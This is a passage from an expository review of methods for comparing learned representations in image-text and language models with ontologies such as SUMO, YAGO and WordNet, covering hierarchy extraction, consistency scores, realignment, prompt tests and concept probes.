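Their remedy is to stop early. For each parent, they recorded how similar the training pictures were to the child each picture went on to, and set a threshold that only about 1% of the pictures fell below. If a new picture's similarity is below the threshold, the program stops at the parent and returns, say, "vehicle" instead of guessing between car and ship. In the four-vector example, the picture at 50.5° has a similarity of only 0.81 to the nearer parent, so with a threshold of 0.85 at the top, the program would not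 label it an animal or a vehicle.

Early stopping helped on the larger sets by one measure but not by another. The first measure was the distance from each answer to the last correct point on its path, scaled to the size of the tree. With picture vectors on ImageNet, this distance fell from 0.227 to 0.178. On CIFAR-10 it rose slightly, from 0.060 to 0.069. This measure favours early stopping when most full descents end in the wrong leaf, because stopping anywhere after the wrong turn leaves the answer closer to the last correct point. The second measure was the distance to the true class in SUMO, which early stopping did not reduce. On ImageNet the average was 4.4 steps with early stopping and 4.0 without, a difference the team regards as insignificant.

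### Measures for comparing a tree with an ontology

The references were SUMO, YAGO 3 (an older version of YAGO) and OpenCyc, the freely available part of Cyc. To get hierarchies from them, Schwalbe and colleagues counted both subclass and instance links as parent relations, which removes the distinction between "a cat is an animal" and "Felix is a cat". They also deleted links wherever a chain of parents led back to its start.

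Each leaf class must then be matched to a concept in the reference, which can introduce errors. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) compared distances between CIFAR-100 classes in CLIP with their distances in WordNet. An automatic mapping included wrong meanings for 13 of the 100 classes, such as sealing wax for "seal" and a sweater for "turtle". Correcting these by hand raised the correlation between the two sets of distances only slightly, for example from 0.36 to 0.38 in one version of CLIP. The mapping errors therefore don't explain why the correlation is so modest.

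Tree edit distance compares whole trees by counting the fewest operations that turn one into the other, where an operation deletes a node, inserts a node or renames a leaf. Dividing this count by the number of operations needed to delete the first tree and build the second from nothing gives a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for identical trees. For example, renaming two leaves turns a tree that pairs cat with car and dog with truck into the correct four-class tree. Each tree has seven nodes, so deleting one and building the other takes 14 operations, and the score is 2/14, or 0.14. This is close to a perfect score even though both pairs are wrong.

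The score therefore needs a baseline for trees of the same size. Schwalbe and colleagues generated random pairs of binary trees and found an average score of about 0.35 for trees with very few leaves and about 0.54 for trees with 1,000. To score an extracted tree against an ontology, they searched the ontology for the valid tree with the smallest edit distance from it. This search takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used scores based on lowest common ancestors instead.

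The lowest common ancestor of a group of classes is the most specific concept that covers them all, as "bird" covers ostrich and crane. Their main score, hierarchical consistency, assigns every parent in the tree the lowest common ancestor of its leaves. It then goes through the links of the tree one at a time. If the ontology has a downward path of n steps from the parent's concept to the child's, the link scores

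min(1, 2/n)

and if there is no such path, it scores 0. The tree's score is the average over all its links. One or two steps earn full marks, so skipping a single level costs nothing.

Bad groupings lose surprisingly few points under this formula. Suppose the reference has "thing" at the top, "animal" and "vehicle" below it, cat and dog under "animal", and car and truck under "vehicle". The correct tree scores 1. In a tree that pairs cat with car and dog with truck, the lowest common ancestor of each pair is "thing", two steps above every leaf, so all four links to leaves still score 1. The two upper links go from "thing" to "thing", so if zero steps count as full agreement, the wrong tree also scores 1. With a deeper reference it would lose some points, but not many. The team's program may be stricter than the formula, since in their example a link from "canine" to "equine" scores 0, which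 suggests that the program compares the parents' names.

The results for birds suggest the weakness is real. With text vectors on CUB, descent found the right species for about 1% of the pictures, yet the trees' consistency with SUMO averaged 0.98. General ontologies probably have few subdivisions between "bird" and a particular species, so almost any grouping of birds agrees with them. Schwalbe and colleagues give random baselines for edit distance but not for consistency, so its absolute values are hard to judge.

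### Pictures against text

The main finding is that image encoders separate classes better, while text encoders produce hierarchies that match human taxonomies better. The difference in class separation is large. Across models and datasets, direct accuracy averaged 74% with leaf vectors from images and 52% with leaf vectors from text, and faithfulness averaged 63% and 39%, respectively. The text encoders' advantage in hierarchical consistency is small, averaging 0.015 with a standard deviation of 0.032. The figures for each dataset, with YAGO as the reference, follow.

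| Classes | Leaf vectors from | Direct accuracy | Tree accuracy | Consistency with YAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | pictures | 88% | 85% | 0.708 |
| CIFAR-10 | text | 83% | 74% | 0.710 |
| CIFAR-100 | pictures | 66% | 41% | 0.713 |
| CIFAR-100 | text | 56% | 20% | 0.757 |
| CUB | pictures | 75% | 43% | 0.871 |
| CUB | text | 4% | 1% | 0.824 |
| ImageNet | pictures | 69% | 26% | 0.775 |
| ImageNet | text | 63% | 3% | 0.795 |

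The test inputs were always pictures, which favoured the picture-based leaves because they were the same kind of vector. Those leaves also came from labelled training pictures of the classes being tested, so neither half is quite a comparison of two encoders. The accuracies show that a text vector is a worse stand-in for a set of pictures than an average of such pictures, but not that the text encoder confuses the classes.

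The text trees had an advantage in the comparison with ontologies because Schwalbe and colleagues made the text vectors from prompts based on WordNet's synonyms and definitions. WordNet defines a cat as a "feline mammal", so the vector for cat already contained part of the taxonomy, as did the vectors for other mammals. Some of the better match may have come from the prompts. Repeating the comparison with bare class names would help show how much.

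Whether text trees or picture trees score higher also depends on the reference ontology. On CIFAR-10, text trees scored 0.020 higher than picture trees against OpenCyc, about the same against YAGO and 0.004 lower against SUMO. For the birds, picture trees scored higher against YAGO and OpenCyc, and text trees scored higher against SUMO. Text trees scored higher on average, and the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.002), but a team that used only one ontology and one set of classes could easily have reported the opposite.

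A better-supported result is that a model's image and text encoders produce very different trees. The edit distance between the two trees averaged between 0.56 and 0.65, depending on the model, which is slightly higher than for random trees. Some of that distance may come from shape, since two lopsided trees can need many edits even where they group the same classes together. Still, training a model to match pictures with captions evidently doesn't give both encoders the same hierarchy, so an engineer who checks only the text encoder hasn't checked the one that processes the camera's pictures.

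Schwalbe and colleagues also report a trade-off between accuracy and plausibility. Across the 156 experiments, direct accuracy correlated with consistency at −0.46 for SUMO, −0.30 for YAGO and −0.22 for OpenCyc. But these correlations pool experiments on different sets of classes. Text vectors for birds have the lowest accuracy and some of the highest consistency scores, while CIFAR-10 has the highest accuracy and low consistency, so much of the apparent trade-off could come from the datasets. The trade-off is hard to see between models, since the larger SigLIP had the highest average accuracy (80%) and the highest consistency with both YAGO and SUMO.

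The result also depends on the score. A second measure, cluster consistency, depends on how far each extracted parent is from the lowest common ancestor of its children. With YAGO as the reference, cluster consistency correlated positively with accuracy, at 0.39, so it would be premature to conclude that better classifiers have less human-like hierarchies.

### Decision trees and concept lattices

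A tree places each class in only one branch, so it can group horses with cats by biology or with frogs by background, but not both. A concept lattice allows both. In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, Hirth and Hanika (2022) mark each neuron in a classifier's last hidden layer as high or low for each class. A concept is then a set of classes together with all the marks they share, provided no other class has all those marks. Concepts can overlap and have several parents, so horse could belong to one concept with the mammals and to another with the outdoor animals.

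They also measured faithfulness more directly, by counting how often a nearest-class rule in that layer gave the same label as the network. Across 24 ImageNet models, agreement ranged from 57.5% to 99.9% with exact activations. Reducing activations to high and low was much riskier. Agreement for DenseNet201 fell from 97% to zero because its neurons never output negative numbers, so a threshold of zero cannot separate high activations from low ones.

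The lattices are also very large. On a collection of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetable, a layer of 16 neurons produced between 126,487 and 134,100 concepts, and a layer of 32 produced between 3.5 and 3.8 million. Both are too many for an expert to check against a taxonomy by eye. A clustering tree over the same classes would have 130 parent nodes, which a person could read in an afternoon, but it would leave out every grouping that cuts across the main one.

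Before clustering was used on image-text models, *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) applied it to ordinary classifiers, using the final layer's weights for each class as that class's vector. To classify a picture, it multiplies the probabilities along each path through the tree and picks the leaf with the highest product, so a confident decision lower down can outweigh an uncertain one at the top. Even so, the tree was much less accurate than the original network on larger sets of classes. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet18 classifier was right for 75.9% of the pictures and its tree for 61.9%.

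To close the gap, Wan and colleagues retrained the network with an extra penalty for taking wrong branches in the tree. The tree's accuracy then rose to 77.1%, slightly above the original classifier's. With the human-written WordNet hierarchy instead of the network's own, it reached only 74.1%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy was 64.2% with the network's own hierarchy and 60.3% with WordNet's.

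Their explanation is that WordNet groups classes by meaning, not appearance. It places birds with cats, but photographs of birds look more like photographs of planes because both show the sky. The sky is only background, though, so the grouping that raises accuracy here may result from a Clever Hans effect, in which a model relies on an incidental cue.

### Realignment

When a tree disagrees with the reference, Schwalbe and colleagues propose to correct it without retraining the image-text model. They leave the model as it is and add a small network after it, which moves each vector to a new position. To decide where the vectors should go, they first set a target distance for every pair of training pictures x and x′ from classes C and C′:

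target distance = 2 · d(x, x′) + d_tree(C, C′)/Z − 2 · d(e(C), e(C′))

The first term keeps the pictures' original arrangement. The second adds the number of steps between their classes in the desired tree, scaled by Z, and the third subtracts the original distance between the classes. For two pictures of the same class, only the first term remains. UMAP, a standard method for arranging points, finds positions that roughly fit these distances, and the small network learns to reproduce the moves for new pictures.

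The team tried this with four models on CIFAR-10. In one experiment, the desired trees were the three valid SUMO trees closest to the extracted tree. The table shows how much of the original distance to the SUMO trees remained, and how direct accuracy changed when the class vectors came from pictures or from text.

| Model | Distance remaining | Accuracy, picture vectors | Accuracy, text vectors |
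|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 79% | 80% → 68% | 75% → 55% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 73% | 96% → 84% | 95% → 73% |
| FLAVA | 71% | 92% → 78% | 89% → 67% |
| SigLIP | 89% | 93% → 82% | 91% → 75% |

Schwalbe and colleagues call the loss of accuracy moderate, but for CLIP with picture vectors the error rate rose from about 4% to 16%, while the edit distance fell by about a quarter. After realignment, the edit distances to the SUMO trees were still between 0.39 and 0.41. Random pairs of small binary trees average about 0.35, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because SUMO trees need not be binary.

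Realignment worked best in an experiment that aimed instead to make a model's picture tree match its text tree. For FLAVA, it reduced the distance between the two trees to 13% of the original, and in one run they matched completely. For SigLIP, the distance grew slightly. The text tree was the target whether or not it was sensible, and for FLAVA this moved cat closer to frog and further from dog, which makes less sense biologically.

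In a third experiment, the team deliberately swapped two classes in the tree and tried to impose the result. In one case with CLIP, they fully imposed a hierarchy in which automobile and frog had changed places. This was a reasonable test of the technique, but it also means that the technique can impose an absurd hierarchy as well as a correct one. A realigned model's agreement with SUMO therefore shows that the added network has learned its targets, but it is no longer independent evidence about what the image-text model learned from its data.

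Whether realignment repairs anything depends partly on which vectors the finished product uses. If a braking system keeps using the original vectors, realignment has changed only the measurement. If it uses the new ones, its behaviour changes, and on the ten classes tested the change was for the worse. The image encoder processes pictures the same way in both cases. Suppose it recognizes horses mainly by grass, and gives a horse in a stable a vector among the cats. The added network receives only that vector, so it will probably move the horse along with the cats, even if the average horse now fits the ontology well.

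There is better evidence of repair from methods that change the network itself. Muttenthaler and colleagues' fine-tuned models improved on several sets of unusual pictures. Wan and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on pictures from 71 classes the networks had never seen, asking only whether each picture showed an animal or a vehicle. The ordinary network was right on 66% of the pictures, and the one retrained with a tree was right on 75%. A comparable test for realignment would use pictures of horses in stables and cats in fields, and compare the errors with and without the added network. Schwalbe and colleagues measured accuracy only on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, where such a fault would rarely show.

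## Testing a model with names and statements taken from an ontology

A researcher can also start from the ontology, giving its names and is-a statements to the model as text and measuring how well the model then classifies pictures or answers questions. This avoids clustering the model's vectors into a tree and comparing that tree with the ontology, but the result depends on how the model responds to particular words.

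### Writing the parents into the prompt

Keser and colleagues proposed a test of this kind for image-text models. They put the names of a class's ancestors before its own name, from the top of the hierarchy down, so "cat" becomes "animal, pet, cat". The model then classifies images zero-shot using these longer descriptions. Accuracy should stay high if the added context fits the model's vectors for pictures of the class. A drop would suggest a conflict with the ontology, and the classes with the most errors would show where the conflict is.

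For a trial on CIFAR-10, they used a tree that Wan and colleagues had provided for the ten classes, and named its parent nodes in two ways. First, they took the closest matching superclass from WordNet. Second, they asked GPT-4 for a superclass of the classes below each parent.

| Version of CLIP | No parents | WordNet names | GPT-4 names | Names from the model's own tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
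| ViT-B-32 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| ViT-L-14 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Accuracy fell by 33 to 49 points with the external names. The models mostly misclassified the classes whose parents had technical names, such as "non-mammalian vertebrate". Keser and colleagues conclude that what the models learned either is inconsistent with these parts of the ontologies or doesn't include them. These are very different findings, because errors on a word that was rare in the training data don't show that the model learned anything inconsistent with the ontology.

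The WordNet and GPT-4 names label the same tree, so both group the classes in the same way. If the test measured agreement with the grouping, both sets of names should have given the same accuracy. For ViT-B-32 the accuracies differ by 13 points, and only the wording can explain that difference. The other 36 points of the loss could also come from wording, because both sets add words that the model may handle badly.

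Adding a parent also makes the descriptions of related classes more alike. In the earlier example, the vectors for cat and dog were (4, 1) and (3, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.94. If the word "animal" added (6, 3) to each, they would become (10, 4) and (9, 5), with a similarity of 0.99. CLIP's text encoder doesn't simply add vectors, but "animal, pet, cat" and "animal, pet, dog" do share two of their three words. A small distortion could then be enough to swap the two classes, even in a model that groups cats and dogs exactly as the ontology does. Mistaking cats for trucks would therefore be evidence that the model hasn't learned the hierarchy, but mistaking cats for dogs would not. Keser and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, which counts both mistakes equally.

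The last column of the table seems to repeat an earlier experiment. Its three figures are identical to the accuracies that Keser and colleagues got earlier by descending the extracted trees. They also write that the names in this column caused no change from the baseline, although the figures are 2 to 4 points lower. Because these names come from the tree extracted from each model, the column should show whether longer descriptions lower accuracy by themselves. If it does repeat the earlier experiment, the test has no control, and longer and stranger prompts could have caused the whole drop.

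### Parent names that improve classification

The idea of adding ancestors to a prompt came from work with the opposite aim. Ge, Ren and colleagues added WordNet names to CLIP's class descriptions to make CLIP more accurate, in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022). They had noticed that CLIP ranked the right class first for 64% of ImageNet pictures but had it among its top five for 89%. Many of the near misses came from the class names. For instance, CLIP put 96% of the pictures labelled "tusker" in other elephant classes such as "Asian elephant", whose names contain "elephant".

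Their method has three steps:

1. Pick out the uncertain pictures, meaning those whose predicted class changes when one rewords the prompt or flips the picture from left to right.
2. For each of the five leading classes, write new descriptions that include its WordNet parent, such as "tusker which is a kind of elephant". If the class has children in WordNet, write descriptions for them as well.
3. Give each class the score of its best description, and choose the class with the highest score.

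The accuracy of the CLIP model ViT-B/16 rose from 21.6% to 38.7% on the uncertain pictures and from 64.2% to 67.8% on all of ImageNet.

WordNet names helped in one experiment and did great damage in the other. Ge and colleagues used one parent instead of the whole chain, put it in an ordinary English phrase, and did not change the confident predictions. They also removed very abstract names, such as "physical entity", and rare academic ones. WordNet's parent for sea anemone is "anthozoan", and they found that such words made CLIP's predictions less robust. Names of this kind did the most harm in Keser and colleagues' test. A model could group sea anemones with corals and still handle the word "anthozoan" badly.

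The improvement is not good evidence that CLIP shares WordNet's hierarchy either. CLIP's developers wrote 80 prompt templates for ImageNet, such as "A photo of a big …", and averaging over them requires no ontology. Ge and colleagues measured accuracy with the templates, with WordNet, and with both.

| Test set | Class name only | With WordNet | With 80 templates | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
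| ImageNet | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet-v2 | 58.1% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 56.9% | 59.5% | 60.2% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 26.1% | 29.2% | 30.6% | 31.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 44.7% | 47.3% | 48.5% | 48.3% |

The templates alone raised accuracy more than WordNet did on every set. With the templates in use, adding WordNet raised accuracy by half a point at most, and slightly lowered it on the sketches. WordNet probably helped mostly by improving the wording.

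Even meaningless words can have this effect. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) reports that adding random words and characters to CLIP's prompts made it as accurate as adding class descriptions written by a GPT model. Adding the names of broader concepts improved accuracy somewhat further, particularly where the class names were vague or ambiguous.

A fairer version of Keser and colleagues' test would therefore compare three prompts for each class: one with its true ancestors, one with random words of the same length, and one with the ancestors of an unrelated class, such as "vehicle, cat". If accuracy were much higher with the true ancestors than with the unrelated ones, one could conclude that the model links pictures of cats with "animal" more than with "vehicle", even if adding words lowers accuracy overall. But this would only show an association between pictures and words. The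 prompt "whiskers, fur, cat" might work just as well, although whiskers and fur are not ancestors of "cat" in an ontology.

### Asking a language model whether one concept falls under another

Language models take whole statements as input, so researchers can test them directly on the is-a relation, which is called "subsumption" in description logic. *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with four OWL ontologies: Schema.org, which describes data on web pages, and large ontologies of diseases, foods and genes. The test sentences have the form "It is a cat? …, it is an animal", and the model fills the gap with a word such as "yes" or "no".

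A reasoner supplied the true statements. False ones were harder to find because, under the open-world assumption, a link that doesn't follow from the ontology may still be true. He et al. therefore assumed that two concepts were disjoint if this was consistent with the ontology and no named concept fell under both. About half of their false statements paired random concepts, and the rest paired siblings, such as two diseases with the same parent. They also wrote a program that turns logical definitions into English, to ask about complex concepts like "seed that derives from some Helianthus annuus" (the sunflower).

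The models came from the 2019 RoBERTa family. The table shows the larger model's results with no examples and after training on a few examples of each answer. The last column gives the baseline, a simple classifier that uses word2vec, an older method that assigns each word one fixed vector. Guessing would score 50%.

| Statements from | No examples | 4 of each | 128 of each | word2vec, 128 of each |
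|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema.org | 61.7% | 69.4% | 92.9% | 73.0% |
| Disease ontology | 59.8% | 74.0% | 93.4% | 70.8% |
| Food ontology | 60.1% | 71.6% | 92.2% | 71.4% |
| Gene ontology | 54.6% | 67.6% | 91.0% | 66.3% |
| Food ontology, complex concepts | 56.1% | 64.1% | 88.4% | 63.8% |
| Gene ontology, complex concepts | 50.4% | 56.9% | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The low scores without examples don't show that the model lacked the knowledge. On foods, accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across the question wordings He and colleagues tried. A version of RoBERTa trained on biomedical text scored 50% on diseases with no examples, no better than chance, and 95% after 32 examples of each answer.

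The high scores are hard to interpret too. The model may have learned a shortcut from the examples, since the names alone are enough to tell that a sunflower seed is a seed. The design also never tests the direction of the is-a relation, so a model that treated it as symmetric would not lose marks. "It is an animal, so it is a cat" is a bad inference, but it can't appear among the false statements, because cat falls under both concepts and the rule excludes such pairs.

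In *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested remembering a link separately from using it. To test memory, they had RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT complete sentences such as "Person is a particular …", with classes from DBpedia, a public knowledge base. The best model ranked a correct superclass first in 38% of cases with a prompt tuned on a few examples, and in 15% with a hand-written prompt. Guessing the most frequent answers was correct in 8% of cases.

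To test whether the models could use ontological knowledge, Wu and colleagues asked them to draw conclusions about made-up words: "X is a person. Person is an animal. Therefore, X is a particular …". The models did much better with the middle sentence than without it. But that sentence contains the answer, so the researchers questioned whether the improvement came from reasoning or just from priming, the tendency to produce a word that appeared recently. Leaving the sentence out makes the test more informative, because the model has to supply the link itself. They gave this version to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with 20 answers to choose from.

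| Conclusion | Link neither stated nor remembered | Link remembered but not stated | Link stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is a person, so X is an animal | 19.0% | 91.9% | 97.4% |
| X is a subclass of person, so X is a subclass of animal | 20.8% | 92.4% | 97.0% |

A link counted as remembered if the model chose the right superclass in the memory test. Priming can't explain the 92% scores, because the answer did not appear in the premises. These scores suggest that the model applied links it had learned in training to things it had never encountered. But some of the difference may arise because a class with an obvious superclass is easy in both tests.

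Later models can also work with an ontology supplied in the prompt. *Can Large Language Models Understand DL-Lite Ontologies?* (2024) gave models an entire ontology in a simple description logic, and they judged is-a statements well in most cases, as long as the ontology was fairly small. A good score on this test shows that a model can read and apply a specification, but not how it groups concepts without the specification.

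### Inheritance of properties

Is-a links are useful largely because properties pass down them. If every dog has a property and every corgi is a dog, then every corgi has it:

Corgi ⊑ Dog and Dog ⊑ Daxable together imply Corgi ⊑ Daxable

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) told four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters that dogs are daxable, then asked whether corgis are. They used an invented word so that no model could have read the answer. They tested 2,016 pairs like this one, where the second concept belongs to the category named by the first, and 2,016 where it does not. In half of the pairs where it does not, the second concept resembled the category, and in the other half it did not.

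The models gave the right answer for 79% to 90% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also more likely to answer "yes" the more similar the two concepts were, with a rank correlation between 0.59 and 0.68 for a similarity measure fitted to people's odd-one-out choices. By that measure, a bee (0.92) is closer to the category of birds than a penguin is (0.82), so a model that relied on similarity alone would extend a property of birds to bees before penguins. The four models did not rely on similarity alone, since on average they mostly favoured "yes" even for the less typical members of a category. But when Rodriguez and colleagues traced the inference to particular parts of the activation space, they found taxonomy and similarity entangled there.

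An OWL ontology doesn't represent this gradation, since a penguin inherits the properties of birds exactly as a robin does. People's judgments do show it, which may be partly due to how English expresses generalizations. "Birds fly" is an acceptable sentence although penguins don't fly, so a model that hesitates over penguins may have understood "birds are daxable" well. Using "every bird is daxable" instead would help to show whether the model is reading the sentence loosely or hasn't learned that penguins are birds.

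### Transitivity and consistency

Researchers can also check a model's answers against each other, without any reference ontology. If a model accepts that cats are mammals and that mammals are animals, but denies that cats are animals, at least one answer is wrong whichever ontology is right. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) applies this idea to relations of time, space and kinship. For an ordering of N things, such as events in time, its score is:

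inconsistency = (fewest answers to reverse so that no contradiction remains) / (N(N − 1)/2)

Inconsistency is the number of answers that have to change divided by the number of pairs. Five events make ten pairs, so if two answers have to change, the inconsistency is 0.2. Even strong reasoning models of the time were not fully consistent. A similar score would work for is-a relations, with some allowance for unrelated concepts. It would protect against errors in the reference, but it can't replace the reference, because a model that put every animal under "vehicle" could be perfectly consistent.

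More recent results are better, at least when the prompt supplies the facts. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 open-weight models with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two relationships among three entities and a question about another relationship that followed from them. The 14 settings included family trees, age comparisons and equivalences. Sufficiently large models answered reliably in most settings, even when the entity names were new to them.

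Whether a model chains relations can depend on how it learned them. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) found that small transformers that had to read neighbouring pairs from the prompt learned to match and copy them. They chained the pairs only if their training also included more distant pairs. Large language models made more transitive inferences when the prompt suggested a straight line than when it suggested a circle, so a model that fails a transitivity test may pass it with a different prompt.

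Tests that use real concepts probably overstate how well a model reasons with them, because most true is-a statements also sound plausible. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses taxonomic chains such as siameses, cats and felines. If a model confuses what follows with what sounds true, it may accept "siameses are felines" whether or not the premises support it.

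### From correct answers to internal structure

The way a model is tested affects the result, even when the model has evidently learned something about the relation in question. In *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025), models listed the parts of various objects and then sometimes failed a test on those same parts. They did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to plain sentences instead of asking questions.

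Results also depend on which concepts are tested. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) gave models lists of ten Italian words and tested whether they could pick the category. The models did better with everyday categories such as "fir" than with broader ones such as "plant". They were nearly perfect on animals and vehicles but poor on furnishings, hobbies and stationery. CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles, so if image-text models have the same strengths, their scores on it will overstate how well they do on other concepts.

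None of these experiments can show directly whether a correct answer comes from a hierarchy inside the model, because nobody knows what such a hierarchy would look like in a model trained on ordinary text. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) therefore built their own hierarchy, a tree of eight invented entities with nonsense names and three levels of branching. Entities under the same branch shared made-up properties. The researchers added sentences about these properties to the ordinary training text of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, where they made up about 2–4% of the tokens. No sentence stated which entities belonged together.

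The researchers also gave one entity an extra property that its nearest relative never had in the training text. They then measured how far the models extended it to that relative:

induction advantage = log p(relative's property) − average log p(outsiders' properties)

Both terms are for the same entity, whose own training sentences included neither kind of property. A positive difference means the model extends properties within a category more than across categories. The difference was positive after training and disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues left out the shared properties that defined the tree.

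They then clustered the activations for the eight entities. They could not recover the tree before training, but afterwards they recovered it perfectly for a model with 1 billion parameters and almost perfectly for one with 160 million. Eight entities fit into a balanced binary tree in 315 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. This is the best evidence so far that a model's answers can reflect a hierarchy in its activations, though the domain was tiny and unusually tidy.

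Sobotka and colleagues tested whether a model extends a property from one member of a category to another, such as from a robin to a sparrow, which is a different inference from inheritance. If a robin has some property, it does not follow that a sparrow has it, and under the open-world assumption an ontology would leave the question open. A model that makes this inference has learned the categories, but it will also assert things that the ontology doesn't support.

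With the same amount of added text, the effect was weaker in larger models. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can store each fact separately and so need shared categories less, and the larger models did memorize the facts faster. If that also holds for ordinary knowledge, a large model that has learned little of the hierarchy could answer a long list of is-a questions correctly from separate facts, and score the same as a model with a well-organized hierarchy.

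## Locating ontology concepts in a network's internal states

A model can answer is-a questions correctly from separately stored facts, so some researchers look for the concepts in its activations instead. They can train a probe to detect a concept from an ontology, such as "cat", or they can pick a neuron and search the ontology for the concept that best describes what activates it. Both methods link part of the network to a concept in the ontology. Researchers still have to test whether the network uses that concept and relates it to others as the ontology does.

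### Probes for concepts in pictures of trains

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, started from concepts. They used simple drawings of three types of train, A, B and C, which differ in their wagons. They trained a separate image network to recognize each type, using 25,000 pictures per network, and each network was about 99% accurate. The training labels gave only the type and did not include concepts such as "freight train".

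The researchers wrote the ontology themselves, and it defines the types step by step. A wagon with a circle inside is a passenger car, and a wagon with only other shapes inside is a freight wagon. A train with at least two freight wagons is a freight train. A train is long if it has at least two long wagons or at least three wagons of any kind. A type B train is either a passenger train or a long freight train.

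For each concept, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained a small probe, which they call a mapping network, to predict whether a picture shows an instance of the concept. The probe's input is the activations from the last part of the image network, more than 10,000 numbers. Each probe had either a single neuron or layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. They trained each one on 800 labelled pictures, used another 200 to choose between versions, and left the image network unchanged.

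The researchers expected to find only the concepts that matter for a network's task, and they defined "matter" in logical terms. Let T be the ontology's axioms and A a set of simple facts about a train x. Concept C₁ is relevant to concept C₂ if, for some choice of A:

- T and A do not imply C₂(x).
- T, A and C₁(x) together do imply C₂(x), without contradiction.

For example, if we know only that a train is long, we can't tell whether it is type B. If we learn that it is also a freight train, we can, so "freight train" is relevant to type B.

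Relevant concepts generally gave the most accurate probes, with accuracy ranging from 94% to 99.5% for the four that worked best in each network. None of the three types depends on whether a wagon has an open roof, and no probe could detect open roofs from any of the networks. This control shows that the probes weren't simply learning to recognize whatever was visible in the picture. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite then searched for smaller sets of neurons that would give equally accurate probes.

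| Type the network recognizes | Concept | Accuracy with all activations | Accuracy with selected activations | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Empty train | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2 |
| A | War train | 97.2% | 99.3% | 4 |
| A | Has a freight wagon | 93.7% | 92.6% | 453 |
| B | Long train | 96.7% | 97.0% | 534 |
| B | Freight train | 95.2% | 94.9% | 1,247 |
| C | Rural train | 98.2% | 99.2% | 7 |

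On average, the probes needed only about 5% of the activations. They also usually did better than new image networks trained on the same number of pictures, especially when there were few pictures. Evidently, the concepts were easier to read from the trained networks' activations than from the pixels. To see what the probes responded to, the researchers covered parts of each picture with a grey square. Judging by eye, they could make sense of the result in 94% of 1,200 trials. For example, the output of a "passenger car" probe dropped only when the square covered the passenger car.

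One exception was "long train", which a probe could detect in the type C network even though it plays no part in the definition of type C. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite explain that most type C trains in the pictures were long, so the network learned length from this bias in the data. But it's also possible that the network ignores length and the probe predicts "long" whenever the activations indicate type C. We can't tell from the probe's accuracy which explanation is right.

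### From probe outputs to a justification

The outputs of the probes are statements in the ontology's vocabulary, so a reasoner can work with them. Suppose the network labels picture i as type B, and the probes report that i is long, is a freight train and is not a passenger train. The reasoner then looks for a justification, which is a set of axioms and facts that implies the network's answer and from which nothing can be removed. Here it has four members:

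- LongTrain(i)
- FreightTrain(i)
- LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain
- TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain

In words, the train is type B because it is a long train and a freight train. A picture can have several justifications, since a train may qualify for its type in more than one way. The researchers generated justifications for 1,000 pictures per network, all showing trains of the type that network recognizes.

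| Network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

"Correct" here means that the probes were right about the train, not that the network reached its answer in this way. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge this, comparing their justifications to a person's explanation after the fact, which may be plausible without describing how the person decided. If the type B network relied on some accidental mark in the pictures, the reasoner would still produce the justification above, provided that the probes could find "long" and "freight" somewhere in the activations.

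The pictures without a justification are more interesting for checking a network, because the network's answer doesn't follow from the concepts that the probes found. This happened in 3% of cases for type B. The network was wrong on only about 1% of its test pictures, so probe errors probably caused most of these cases. Errors in the ontology can't have caused any of them, since the pictures were labelled by the same definitions, but such errors could be a cause with a real ontology.

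### Learning the theory from the network

The same group later removed the need for a finished ontology. Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, still chose the concepts and trained the probes, but a program then searched for logical definitions that reproduce the network's answers. A person can compare the result with an existing ontology. Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, give examples. For type B the program learned:

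TypeB ≡ (FreightTrain ⊓ LongTrain) ⊔ (PassengerTrain ⊓ ¬EmptyTrain)

The original ontology doesn't have the condition "not an empty train". Leaving it out makes no difference, because a passenger train has at least one passenger car, so it can't be empty.

When the program had only concepts about wagons to work with, its definition of type A looked quite unlike the original:

(has a passenger car, or has no freight wagon) and (has a reinforced car, or has no passenger car)

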